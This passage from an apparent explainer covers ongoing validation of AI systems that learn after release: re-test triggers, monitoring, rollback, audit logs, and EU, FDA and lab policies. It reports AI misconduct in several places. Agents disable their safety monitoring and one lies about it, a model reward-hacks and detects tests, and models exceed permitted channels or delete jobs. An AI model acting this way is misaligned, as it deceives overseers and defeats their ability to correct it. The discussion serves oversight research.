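Misalignment is different in this respect. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to what they call measurable deployment, in which the system keeps receiving a reward signal that people can trust. The three-part plan exists because people can't always judge whether an advanced system has behaved well. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, states the general problem: "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." For example, if an agent hides a mistake and the user is pleased, live feedback rewards the concealment. Continued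 learning will then make the agent better at its job and less honest, and its rising scores will look like success.

Freezing a model's weights doesn't fix existing misalignment either. If the model already has a bad goal that its tests missed, a new situation may give it the chance to act on that goal. Freezing does prevent weight updates from introducing a new bad goal, and it gives investigators a fixed model to study after something goes wrong.

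Behdin and colleagues object that human experts limit when and how a system adapts. That is a drawback for a pendulum, but when an agent's motives are in doubt, it gives people an opportunity to catch a bad update before it takes effect.

Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of adaptation, but say that performance declines between rounds. More frequent releases reduce that decline, until they come too quickly for each version to be tested. Their argument is therefore stronger against freezing a system forever than against releasing a tested new version every month.

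### The pull toward systems that learn

Developers may not be willing to wait for those tests. Lyft's matching system, which learns in operation, brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Users want an assistant to stop making mistakes they have repeatedly corrected. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes today's mostly static models as poorly matched to a world that keeps producing new information. According to Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

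It's less clear how much a company loses by waiting. Jackson and colleagues measured improvements of only about 2–3% in users' responses to Composer. A company that waited a few weeks would miss several gains of about that size, which is a real loss but hardly a decisive one. Transformer also quotes commentators who doubt that companies need continual learning at all, because larger models with longer contexts may do just as well.

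Developers would have a much stronger reason to keep updating a deployed model's weights if some work were impossible otherwise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this is true of research that keeps inventing new concepts. He imagines a language model trained on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then given textbooks on the subject. The model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to write each word. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes expects working through this chain to take more steps than the layers allow. Taking notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to read them with the same unchanged weights. A human student can learn the subject because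 studying changes the brain.

Nobody has run this experiment. A commenter replies that a model could write explanations suited to how it processes text, and that reinforcement learning could train it to do so. The commenter adds that automating AI research may not require such deep new concepts, since many easy discoveries remain within existing fields. The nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that outperformed human researchers on the weak-to-strong problem support this second point, at least for a well-defined problem with a clear score.

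If Byrnes is right, the automated researcher at the center of OpenAI's plan is among the systems least suited to a single validation. Developers could freeze its weights and let it learn through notes if the commenter is right, but they would still have to validate what it does with those notes.

### When one validation per release is enough

A single validation can support the whole life of a release if all of these conditions hold:

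- **The test covers the complete system.** Testers examine the model together with the tools, instructions and software that users will get, and with memories as full as the operator will ever let them become.
- **Lasting changes stay within what the testers covered.** The operator freezes the weights and workflow and resets the memory on schedule, or else has a proof that covers every permitted update.
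- **The cases stay similar.** Tasks are short enough that the agent doesn't create its own future cases, and the release has an expiry date before the world has changed much.
- **Testing is faster than the release cycle.** Otherwise the developer has to skip tests or delay versions.
- **No untested version does important work.** This includes versions that only the developer's own staff use.

A customer service chatbot that forgets each conversation and gets a tested update every three months can meet all five. Composer has trouble with the fourth, because a thorough audit takes longer than five hours. An agent that spends three months rewriting a company's software fails the third even with frozen weights and no memory, because its own changes create its later tasks.

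## What would ongoing validation consist of?

When a system doesn't meet those conditions, its developer has to keep checking it after release. The table lists the main ways to do this and how developed each was by late 2026.

| Check | What it involves | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered re-tests | Testing again after a set time, a set amount of learning or a measured drift | Developers test new versions; drift triggers are a proposal |
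| Regression set on live copies | Running fixed test cases on a copy of the deployed system with its real memory | Researchers have tried it with artificial and historical memories |
| Trial updates | Testing an update before users receive it | In use for Cursor's Composer |
| Staged release with rollback | Starting with a few users and withdrawing the system if problems appear | In use at OpenAI |
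| Update logs | Recording what the system learned, when and from what | Prototypes |
| Memory review | Searching stored notes for harmful or spreading content | Experiments and proposals |
| Checks on internal mechanisms | Confirming that the parts of the network behind safe behavior still work | Research proposal |
| Live review | Examining what the system does in real use | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic, with gaps |

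### When to test again

The simplest rule is to repeat the tests on a schedule, such as once a month. This works for slow, steady change but can miss fast change. The customer service agent that learned to hand out refunds went from safe to unsafe within ten rounds of work. An operator could instead test after a set amount of learning, such as every 200 new memories or every ten weight updates, so that busier systems are tested more often. But this rule ignores what the system learned, and one bad note can do more damage than thousands of harmless ones.

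A drift trigger depends on how much a model has changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and automatically re-evaluating them if they move too far. It does not specify how to measure the distance, and says no mature theory of such limits exists.

A developer can use the drift bound to decide when to validate again. Suppose the developer will accept a failure rate of at most 1%, and tests have established that the snapshot fails on at most 0.1% of cases. That leaves 0.9 percentage points for drift. If the shift in cases accounts for 0.4 points, the developer must validate again once the live system and the snapshot behave differently on more than 0.5% of cases. A sample of 1,000 tasks would measure a difference of that size with a margin of error of about 0.4 points, which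 is too imprecise. With 10,000 tasks, the margin is about 0.14 points.

Distance between weights is easier to measure but predicts behavior poorly. In the hair-trigger example, Model B's output doubled after one of its weights rose by only 0.1.

A research system called SafeCoEvo limits drift in a different way. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, freeze the model that does the work and let only the safety layer around it learn. Part of that layer is a guard, a smaller model that judges whether an action is safe. The guard's training minimizes

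loss = *L* + β × *D*(current guard, original guard)

where *L* is lower when the guard judges actions correctly, *D* measures how far its judgments have moved from the original guard's, and β sets how much that movement costs. Over 1,024 tasks, 14.0% ended unsafely with the learning safety layer, compared with 28.4% when the same layer was fixed. Task success also rose, from 43.8% to 76.1%.

The penalty discourages drift but doesn't set a firm limit on it. The system also received the benchmark's safety result after every task, and few deployed systems get feedback that reliable. A developer who used this design would still have to re-validate the guard, since its weights now change.

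Customers who have no access to a model's weights or its original snapshot need another measure. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector for coding agents that compares each user request with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. On records of real sessions, it reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning it would rank a random drifting case above a random normal one 83% of the time. Because the detector scores the user's request instead of the agent's reply, it can warn that a situation resembles past mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether the agent has changed.

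### Testing copies and trial updates

Once a trigger fires, testers can copy the live system, make the copy's memory read-only and run a fixed set of cases on it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues designed their probes to work this way. The copy needs dummy versions of its tools so it can't send real emails or delete real files. Testers also need permission to handle the users' private data in the copy.

A regression set should include some cases that the system only just passes. Otherwise the system's score may stay perfect while its safety margin shrinks, as happened when fine-tuning narrowed Llama 3.1's safety basin. Cases can also become too easy to register further improvement. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based evaluations of AI's contribution to research had begun to "saturate" in this way.

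For weight updates, testers can run the same cases on the new version before any user receives it, as Cursor does for Composer. Cursor's tests include its own benchmark, CursorBench. Jackson and colleagues don't report how large a loss of safety must be for the tests to detect it.

Such a gate can be sensitive to small changes when the test set is small, as in Wang's detector. The detector learns from users' feedback and accepts a change to its settings only if its AUC rises by more than 0.005. Its test set has 50 good and 50 bad prompts, or 2,500 good-bad pairs. If a change corrects the ranking of a single prompt against 13 prompts of the other kind, the AUC rises by 0.0052, which is enough for the detector to accept the change.

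Retrying after a failed validation makes it more likely that a bad update will eventually pass. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing and a developer tries 20 similar ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers who retry should therefore test the version that finally passes on cases they haven't used before.

### The statistics of testing every week

Rare failures make repeated tests hard to interpret. If a system fails a share *p* of cases, the probability of at least one failure in *n* independent probes is

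1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, testers running 600 probes have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But they would have had a 45% chance at the old rate, so a single failure is weak evidence that the system has become worse.

A larger test with a higher threshold separates the two rates better. If testers run 1,850 probes and raise an alarm only after five or more failures, they detect the rise about 95% of the time and get a false alarm about 4% of the time.

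A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Operators may start to ignore the alarms if they keep finding nothing wrong. They could raise the threshold of the 1,850-probe test to eight failures, which would reduce the chance of any false alarm over a year to about 3%. The test would then catch the rise in only 70% of weeks, but it would have a 91% chance of catching it within two weeks.

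Sequential tests, which statisticians have used since the 1940s, make better use of the same data because they combine results across weeks. One version keeps a running ratio:

*R* = (probability of all results so far if *p* = 0.5%) ÷ (probability of the same results if *p* = 0.1%)

Each failure multiplies *R* by 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.995 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.996. The operator raises an alarm if *R* reaches 20. If the failure rate is still 0.1%, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the operator checks *R*. Two failures in the first 50 probes would trigger the alarm, since 25 × 0.996⁴⁸ is about 20.6. If the failure rate is 0.5% from the start, the alarm comes after an average of between about 740 and 1,140 probes.

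This version reacts slowly to a change that comes late. After half a year of good results at 600 probes a week, *R* would typically be below 10⁻¹⁶. If the failure rate then rose to 0.5%, it would take about 10,000 more probes, or 17 weeks, to offset those good results.

A variant called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids the delay by resetting *R* to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then occur eventually, but the operator can choose how often. With an alarm at *R* = 125 and 600 probes a week, they occur about once every 2.8 years. The test detects a rise to 0.5% after an average of about 1,100 probes, or just under two weeks.

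These figures assume that every probe is a new, independent case. If testers run the same 600 cases each week, a case that the system passed last week will probably pass again, so the results carry less information than the formulas suggest. A fixed set is useful for showing which answers have changed, but new random cases are better for estimating the failure rate.

Grading errors can also inflate the measured failure rate. If the grading model flags 0.5% of safe replies as unsafe, the measured rate is about 0.6% when the true rate is 0.1%. False alarms become more frequent as more systems are monitored. A developer that ran the CUSUM test on 500 customized models would get one about every two days.

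### Staged release and rollback

A staged release exposes a system to real use while few people depend on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one for a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group of employees and monitored its work. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access.

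OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that the model remembered instructions less well during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. A new monitor followed the whole session instead of judging each action alone, and could pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

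This is the clearest published case of a developer re-validating a system because of what happened in use. The results are most informative about failures OpenAI already knew of, because the replay used incidents that had prompted the new safeguards. The replays were also inexact, since the model didn't always attempt the same action again and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment perfectly.

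Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has done. During one internal evaluation, OpenAI's model published a result on a public website although its instructions limited it to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in a public contest had already seen the method and built on it.

A pause also depends on someone responding to the first signs of trouble. Before its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, including a June 27 alert from a monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

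Developers can roll back training as well as access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks to keep the model from relearning these habits.

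The same method could work for a model that learns from live use, if the developer keeps old checkpoints and notices the problem early. A rollback also erases anything useful the model has learned since the checkpoint, so more is lost the longer the problem goes unnoticed.

### Logs and stored memories

Investigators need a record of what the system learned so they know how far back to go. The Oxford post proposes mandatory logs for this purpose. If a fault persists once it has appeared, investigators can find the update that introduced it by testing the middle saved version, discarding the half of the history that can't contain the change, and repeating. With 1,000 saved versions, this would take about ten rounds.

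In *Springdrift*, Brady (2026) built an agent whose memory works as such a log. The system adds records without altering old ones, and works out the agent's current memory by replaying the records in order. An investigator can trace a stored fact to the moment the agent recorded it, and see which model calls, tools and safety checks led to a decision. Brady tested one agent with one operator over 23 days. On its 19 working days, the agent produced 24,035 log entries, or about 1,265 a day, so operators would need software to search them.

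A log is only useful if nobody, including the agent, has secretly changed it. Wang's system gives each entry a code calculated from the entries before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident records for every stage of an agent's work.

Logs are less informative about weights than about notes. They can record which data the developer used for an update, but not what the model learned from it. For example, the number sequences that transmitted misalignment would have looked harmless in a log.

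Reading memories is meant to catch problems while they are still spreading. Besides asking the agent itself, developers have several ways to do this, according to Mallen's essay for Redwood Research:

- Developers can train the agent to be honest, which could make its own reports more useful.
- Statistics may reveal an idea that agents mention unusually often, even if no single note looks dangerous.
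- Testers can look for memories that change the agent's behavior in worrying ways.
- The developer can plant a harmful idea in an artificial memory, with the original model's help, and measure how readily it spreads.
- A copy of the model with no access to the shared memory can monitor the agents that use it.

The statistics would be more informative if the log recorded which notes an agent had read before writing a new one. An operator could then estimate *R*, the average number of new notes that each harmful note produces.

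A note's wording is a poor guide to its effects, so it helps to test which memories change behavior. But removing each of 500 notes in turn and running 40 probes each time takes 20,000 runs, and would still miss notes that are harmful only in combination. The detector by Al-Tawaha and colleagues takes less work because it checks only what the agent retrieves for the current task.

A monitor without memory may miss a bad action because it lacks the context. If an agent deletes a folder, for example, the monitor may have no record that the user asked last week to keep it. Such a monitor also uses more compute, since it can't reuse the agent's computation.

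Mallen also suggests keeping several separate memories, so that a harmful idea in one doesn't reach every agent, and storing them as readable text. Readable text may make agents less competitive, though, and agents could still hide messages in it. Mallen expects that using the AI to look for the problem, repeating alignment audits and adding the monitor without memory could together remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. Nobody has tested that combination in a long deployment.

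### Do the mechanisms behind safe behavior survive?

Behavioral tests cover only a small fraction of possible requests. The Oxford post suggests that developers could instead check whether the mechanisms that produce safe behavior are still intact after each update. For example, if researchers had identified 50 internal features that implement refusal, they could examine them after every batch of updates. They might also see a mechanism weaken before the model gave a bad answer.

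Current methods for mapping these features mostly assume a fixed model. According to the post, tracking the features as a model learns is "a research gap, not a solved problem". Liu and colleagues took a step toward this by penalizing changes to refusal features.

A check of this kind could also mislead. One that tested only whether a model recognizes harmful requests would probably have passed the fine-tuned models of Guo and colleagues, even those that answered most of the harmful requests. Testers would need to follow the whole path from the request to the answer.

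They would also need to confirm that the features still cause the model to refuse. They could switch the features off in a copy of the model and see whether refusals disappear. If the copy keeps refusing, the model has come to refuse through some other mechanism that the monitor doesn't track. Even a complete account of how the model refuses would not cover honesty, or whatever else validation is supposed to establish.

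### Reviewing what the system actually does

Live review examines the system's real work, so no one has to predict which cases it will meet. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reads the reasoning and actions of customers' agents and looks for cases where an agent has misread its instructions with serious consequences, such as moving sensitive data. The service can stop some conversations, but for other requests it only sends an alert, and it does not cover an older interface. Because it runs in parallel with the agent, an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that its alerts are not a full audit history.

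Anthropic reviews its own agents' work after the fact, and its April 2026 risk report includes a section on how it evaluates that monitoring. But some agents ran outside the monitoring system, according to a post on rud.is (2026) about the company's August risk report. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. At the end of August, the company said it had extended the monitoring to most other internal work by its leading agents.

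Reviewers can cover a vast amount of material if someone has kept it. For a time, a setting at Anthropic turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biological content in outside contractors' work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

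This audit examined people's requests rather than model drift, but it shows how sampling can miss rare cases. Roughly one in every 100,000 chats was flagged, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had only about a 10% chance of including one.

The monitor needs checking as well. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work, and one agent then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A developer should therefore deny the agent access to the monitor and regularly plant known violations to check that the monitor still detects them. If it catches all of 60 planted cases, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations like those, though real violations may be harder to detect.

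### Could the system learn to pass?

The Oxford post raises an objection to continuous evaluation. If a system learns from everything it does, it also learns from its tests, and may learn to pass them without being safe.

If developers run the tests on a copy and then discard it, the live system can't learn from the tests directly. Developers can still fit it to the tests indirectly, by training on cases it failed or by rejecting updates until one passes. OpenAI found that improving its model's performance on tests built from real incidents also made the model safer in use, so training on failures can be worthwhile. But the cases used for training no longer provide independent evidence, so developers also need cases they never train on.

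A system may also recognize a test it hasn't seen before. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2 at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell an artificial environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Learning in deployment could make this worse, because a model with more experience of real users has more to compare a test with. The Oxford post describes a hypothetical model that gradually becomes more cautious with formal, systematic questions than with casual users, so that its test scores stay the same while its everyday behavior gets worse.

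Copies of real work are harder to recognize as tests than invented scenarios. Testers can also edit a real transcript to change what the model has reason to believe. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the original attack.

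A capable model might notice that a transcript has been edited and recognize the test. Live review is a better defense against a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, because that model will misbehave in the work that reviewers read. Live review offers less protection against a model that assumes it is being watched until it finds a moment when it isn't.

### What a copied memory leaves out

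Mallen doubts that testers can recreate the history behind a real memory. This matters less once a system is in use, because operators can copy the real memory, which contains the results of that history so far. They can't do this before release, when no real memory exists, and a copy can't show what the memory will contain three months later. Operators could run several copies forward on simulated work to look for problems, but the simulation would again lack real users and real consequences.

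A staggered release may give better warning. If a small group of agents starts three months before the rest, testing that group shows how three months of real experience can change them. The warning is weaker if the later agents do different work, or if all agents share one memory and have no separate histories to compare.

### Who does the next audit?

Mallen points out that repeated audits take substantial resources and that the auditing team may already be busy with the next model. Developers publish few figures on the resources their audits take, but some of their responses to problems in 2026 give an idea of the scale.

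By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required each repaired environment to pass review again before further use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In a separate security effort that also began in April, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

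OpenAI has accepted delays too. In an interview quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems. OpenAI had also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks.

Developers can reduce the work by running quick checks on every update and full audits only when a trigger fires. They can also be more selective about which cases they evaluate. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. Cases selected this way are good for finding failures but can't be used directly to estimate how common failures are, so a developer would still need a random sample.

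These examples show that companies will slow down once they have seen a problem, but they give less reason to expect them to pay for a full audit every few months when the last one found nothing.

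## How do laws and company safety policies treat a system that changes after approval?

Most AI rules still center on an assessment before release. Some also let a developer describe future changes at that assessment and make them later without a new assessment, as the European Union does for high-risk AI systems and the United States does for medical devices. The leading AI developers' policies mostly call for a new evaluation when a model has become more capable or is in riskier use, so a model that has only become less careful can go without one.

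### When a change needs a new assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for permitted uses on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself.

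After release, what matters is whether a change is a "substantial modification". By the definition in Article 3(23), a change counts if

the first assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Annex IV also requires the documentation to explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

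Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month. At the first assessment, it documents the retraining method, a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between the scores of equally qualified men and women. A monthly update that stays within those limits needs no new assessment. If the company starts using the tool to decide whom to dismiss, it has changed the intended purpose and must assess the tool again.

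It is less clear how loosely a provider may describe a change. A description such as "the weights will adapt to users' feedback" would cover almost anything that Cursor's Composer might learn. This may be too vague, because the Act requires the provider to determine in advance the effect on performance as well as the change itself. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at the time of the conformity assessment. A provider can't assess an update before its training data exists, but it can set limits on the update's effects and commit to testing each update against them.

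The recital also describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". On that reading, an agent with persistent memory is learning even if its weights never change. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding, so a court could define learning more narrowly.

### Feedback loops and monitoring

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and mitigate any such feedback loops. For example, if the ranking tool underrates graduates of one college, employers will hire few of them. A tool that learns from the performance of the people hired will then get little data that could correct its mistake. Because the rule is about biased outputs, it fits this case better than the case of a coding agent that later has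 to work on its own careless code.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use it to check that the system still complies. This comes closer to ongoing validation than a single assessment does, but the Act leaves much of the method to the provider's monitoring plan. A provider could follow a plan that tracks accuracy and complaints and still miss a gradual decline in the system's honesty.

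Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. This suggests the drafters expected that a system might change substantially while operating, without anyone deciding to redesign it.

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there is little experience of how authorities will apply the exemption for planned changes. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

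### General-purpose models

A coding agent or chatbot is usually not high-risk under the Act unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes. The Act has separate duties for the general-purpose AI (GPAI) models behind such products, and these duties have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The chapter's first principle is that developers should assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life, including after release.

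Under the code, developers run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute or wider access. They must repeat the full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do). For their most capable models, developers must also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions.

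A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers a new assessment must finish the assessment before offering the changed model. Retraining a model on users' reactions is a deliberate change. An agent's accumulated notes are harder to classify, because the developer chose to give the agent memory but did not choose what it would record. If a change that triggers a new assessment is not deliberate, the code gives the developer a reasonable time to respond after becoming aware of it. This protects users only if the developer is looking for such changes.

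A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it as a provider. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 use compute as the main test. The company generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. This threshold is simple to apply but is a poor measure of safety. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet it removed most of a model's refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

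### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new authorization. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its first application. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the FDA's current recommendations for AI.

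Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a hypothetical device flags brain scans with signs of bleeding so that a radiologist reads them first. It works with two brands of scanner and has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of real bleeds.

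1. **Planned changes.** The manufacturer lists a few specific changes. It wants to retrain the model on new scans to raise its sensitivity, and to support a third brand of scanner. The plan states whether people or software will install each update and whether every hospital will get the same one. Detecting tumors would be a new use, so it does not belong in the plan.
2. **Method for each change.** The manufacturer specifies where the new data will come from, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will inform users. For the first change, it sets aside 300 scans with bleeds and 700 without, none of them used in training. The new version passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is at least 87% and it raises no more false alarms than before.
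3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes interact. A model retrained for higher sensitivity might raise more false alarms on the third brand of scanner, for example, even if each change is harmless by itself.

Suppose a retrained version finds 276 of the 300 bleeds, or 92%. The lower end of the interval is about 88%, so the manufacturer can release it if it also passes the false-alarm test. A version that finds 270 has the same 90% sensitivity as the original, but it fails because the lower end of its interval is about 86%. The test is too small to show that this version is good enough. The manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, and lowering the pass mark afterward would depart from what the FDA authorized.

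The impact assessment also compares the changed device with the version that has none of the planned changes. This helps keep small losses from adding up unnoticed over a series of updates.

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The guidance allows automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. But it calls for specific changes that the manufacturer can validate, which suits a model retrained every three months much better than one that changes with every scan. It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized any plan for a device that learns continuously.

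### What triggers a new evaluation at the leading developers?

The table compares three company policies. Google's row uses the version of September 2025.

| Policy | Regular review | Events that trigger more evaluation or analysis | Does it name memory or learning in use as a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | No |
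| OpenAI, May 2026 | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | An updated model, a material change in capabilities or risk, riskier uses or integrations, or a serious incident | No, though "integrations" might include memory |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Assessments at various points before and after deployment | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No |

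Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on regularly scheduled risk reports. Each report covers every model then in public use, including the results of alignment tests, so a model that had drifted should in principle be reviewed within about six months. Drift would not trigger an earlier review, because the off-cycle triggers concern new public models and riskier internal ones. If Anthropic updated a model every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, users would receive roughly 440 to 880 versions between reports.

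The policy does cover some systems that never reach the public. At a minimum, Anthropic must include any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The automated researcher in OpenAI's 2023 plan would fit that description.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the broadest list of triggers. The company may run lighter tests whenever it has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed, which could include changes caused by memory. It also treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. Most usefully for a changing system, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that judgment. It could list adding shared memory as one of those conditions, but the framework does not require this.

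The framework is narrower than the European code in one respect. OpenAI considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, while the code allows an update to be skipped only if the model's propensities and affordances have not changed either. In many of the experiments on memory and fine-tuning, agents became less careful without becoming more capable, and a trigger based on capabilities would miss that change.

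The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the same gap, because its trigger for later versions of a model depends on new capabilities or better performance. Google replaced that version in April 2026. The essay *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the update restructured the section on risk management, so the exact trigger may now differ. The essay criticizes the new version for still relying on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

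These documents also differ in legal force. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, California's SB 53 binds large developers to the commitments in their published frameworks. OpenAI's framework for this law is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and the company has a separate document for SB 53. The law also requires a report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it leaves each developer to explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. A developer that considers only capabilities could therefore release a less honest version without a new report.

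### Do the White House audits cover systems after release?

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that under the accord, companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks these controls, an independent auditor assesses whether they work, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

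The auditor's task is therefore to examine the controls rather than retest the model. If a company's controls include monthly tests on copies of its agents with their real memories, the auditor can check that the tests happen and that someone acts on the results. If the controls cover only hacking, the auditor could find that they work perfectly while the agents become less honest. A White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* later described the auditor's role more broadly, as "to monitor model safety".

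The companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published commitments also do not specify how often audits must take place or which changes should prompt another. The January standards could fill that gap by requiring companies to repeat certain tests after a given amount of learning.

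### What would carry over to general agents?

A developer could write a change control plan for an agent if the plan listed the ways the agent is allowed to change rather than everything it might learn. For a coding agent, the plan might freeze the weights and allow up to 500 text notes per customer, with no sharing between customers. Each week, the developer would run a fixed set of tests on copies of the memory and stop the agent from adding notes if the failure rate exceeded a preset limit. The impact assessment would consider how the notes might interact with the agent's tools.

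This would keep the most valuable feature of the FDA's procedure, which is that the manufacturer commits to a test and a pass mark before it has a new version it wants to release. Developers of general agents could adopt that now, without a law. They wouldn't need to foresee what an agent will learn. The FDA doesn't see the retrained weights in advance either, and instead authorizes a procedure for deciding which versions are good enough.

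The procedure depends on a good test, which is harder to build for a general agent. The 1,000 brain scans cover nearly all of the device's job, and radiologists can usually tell which patients had a bleed. A general agent may write software one day and negotiate with a supplier the next, so no set of 1,000 tasks covers its job as fully. Its errors are also harder to count. In the audit by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a human reviewer confirmed only about half of the violations that a model-based procedure had flagged.

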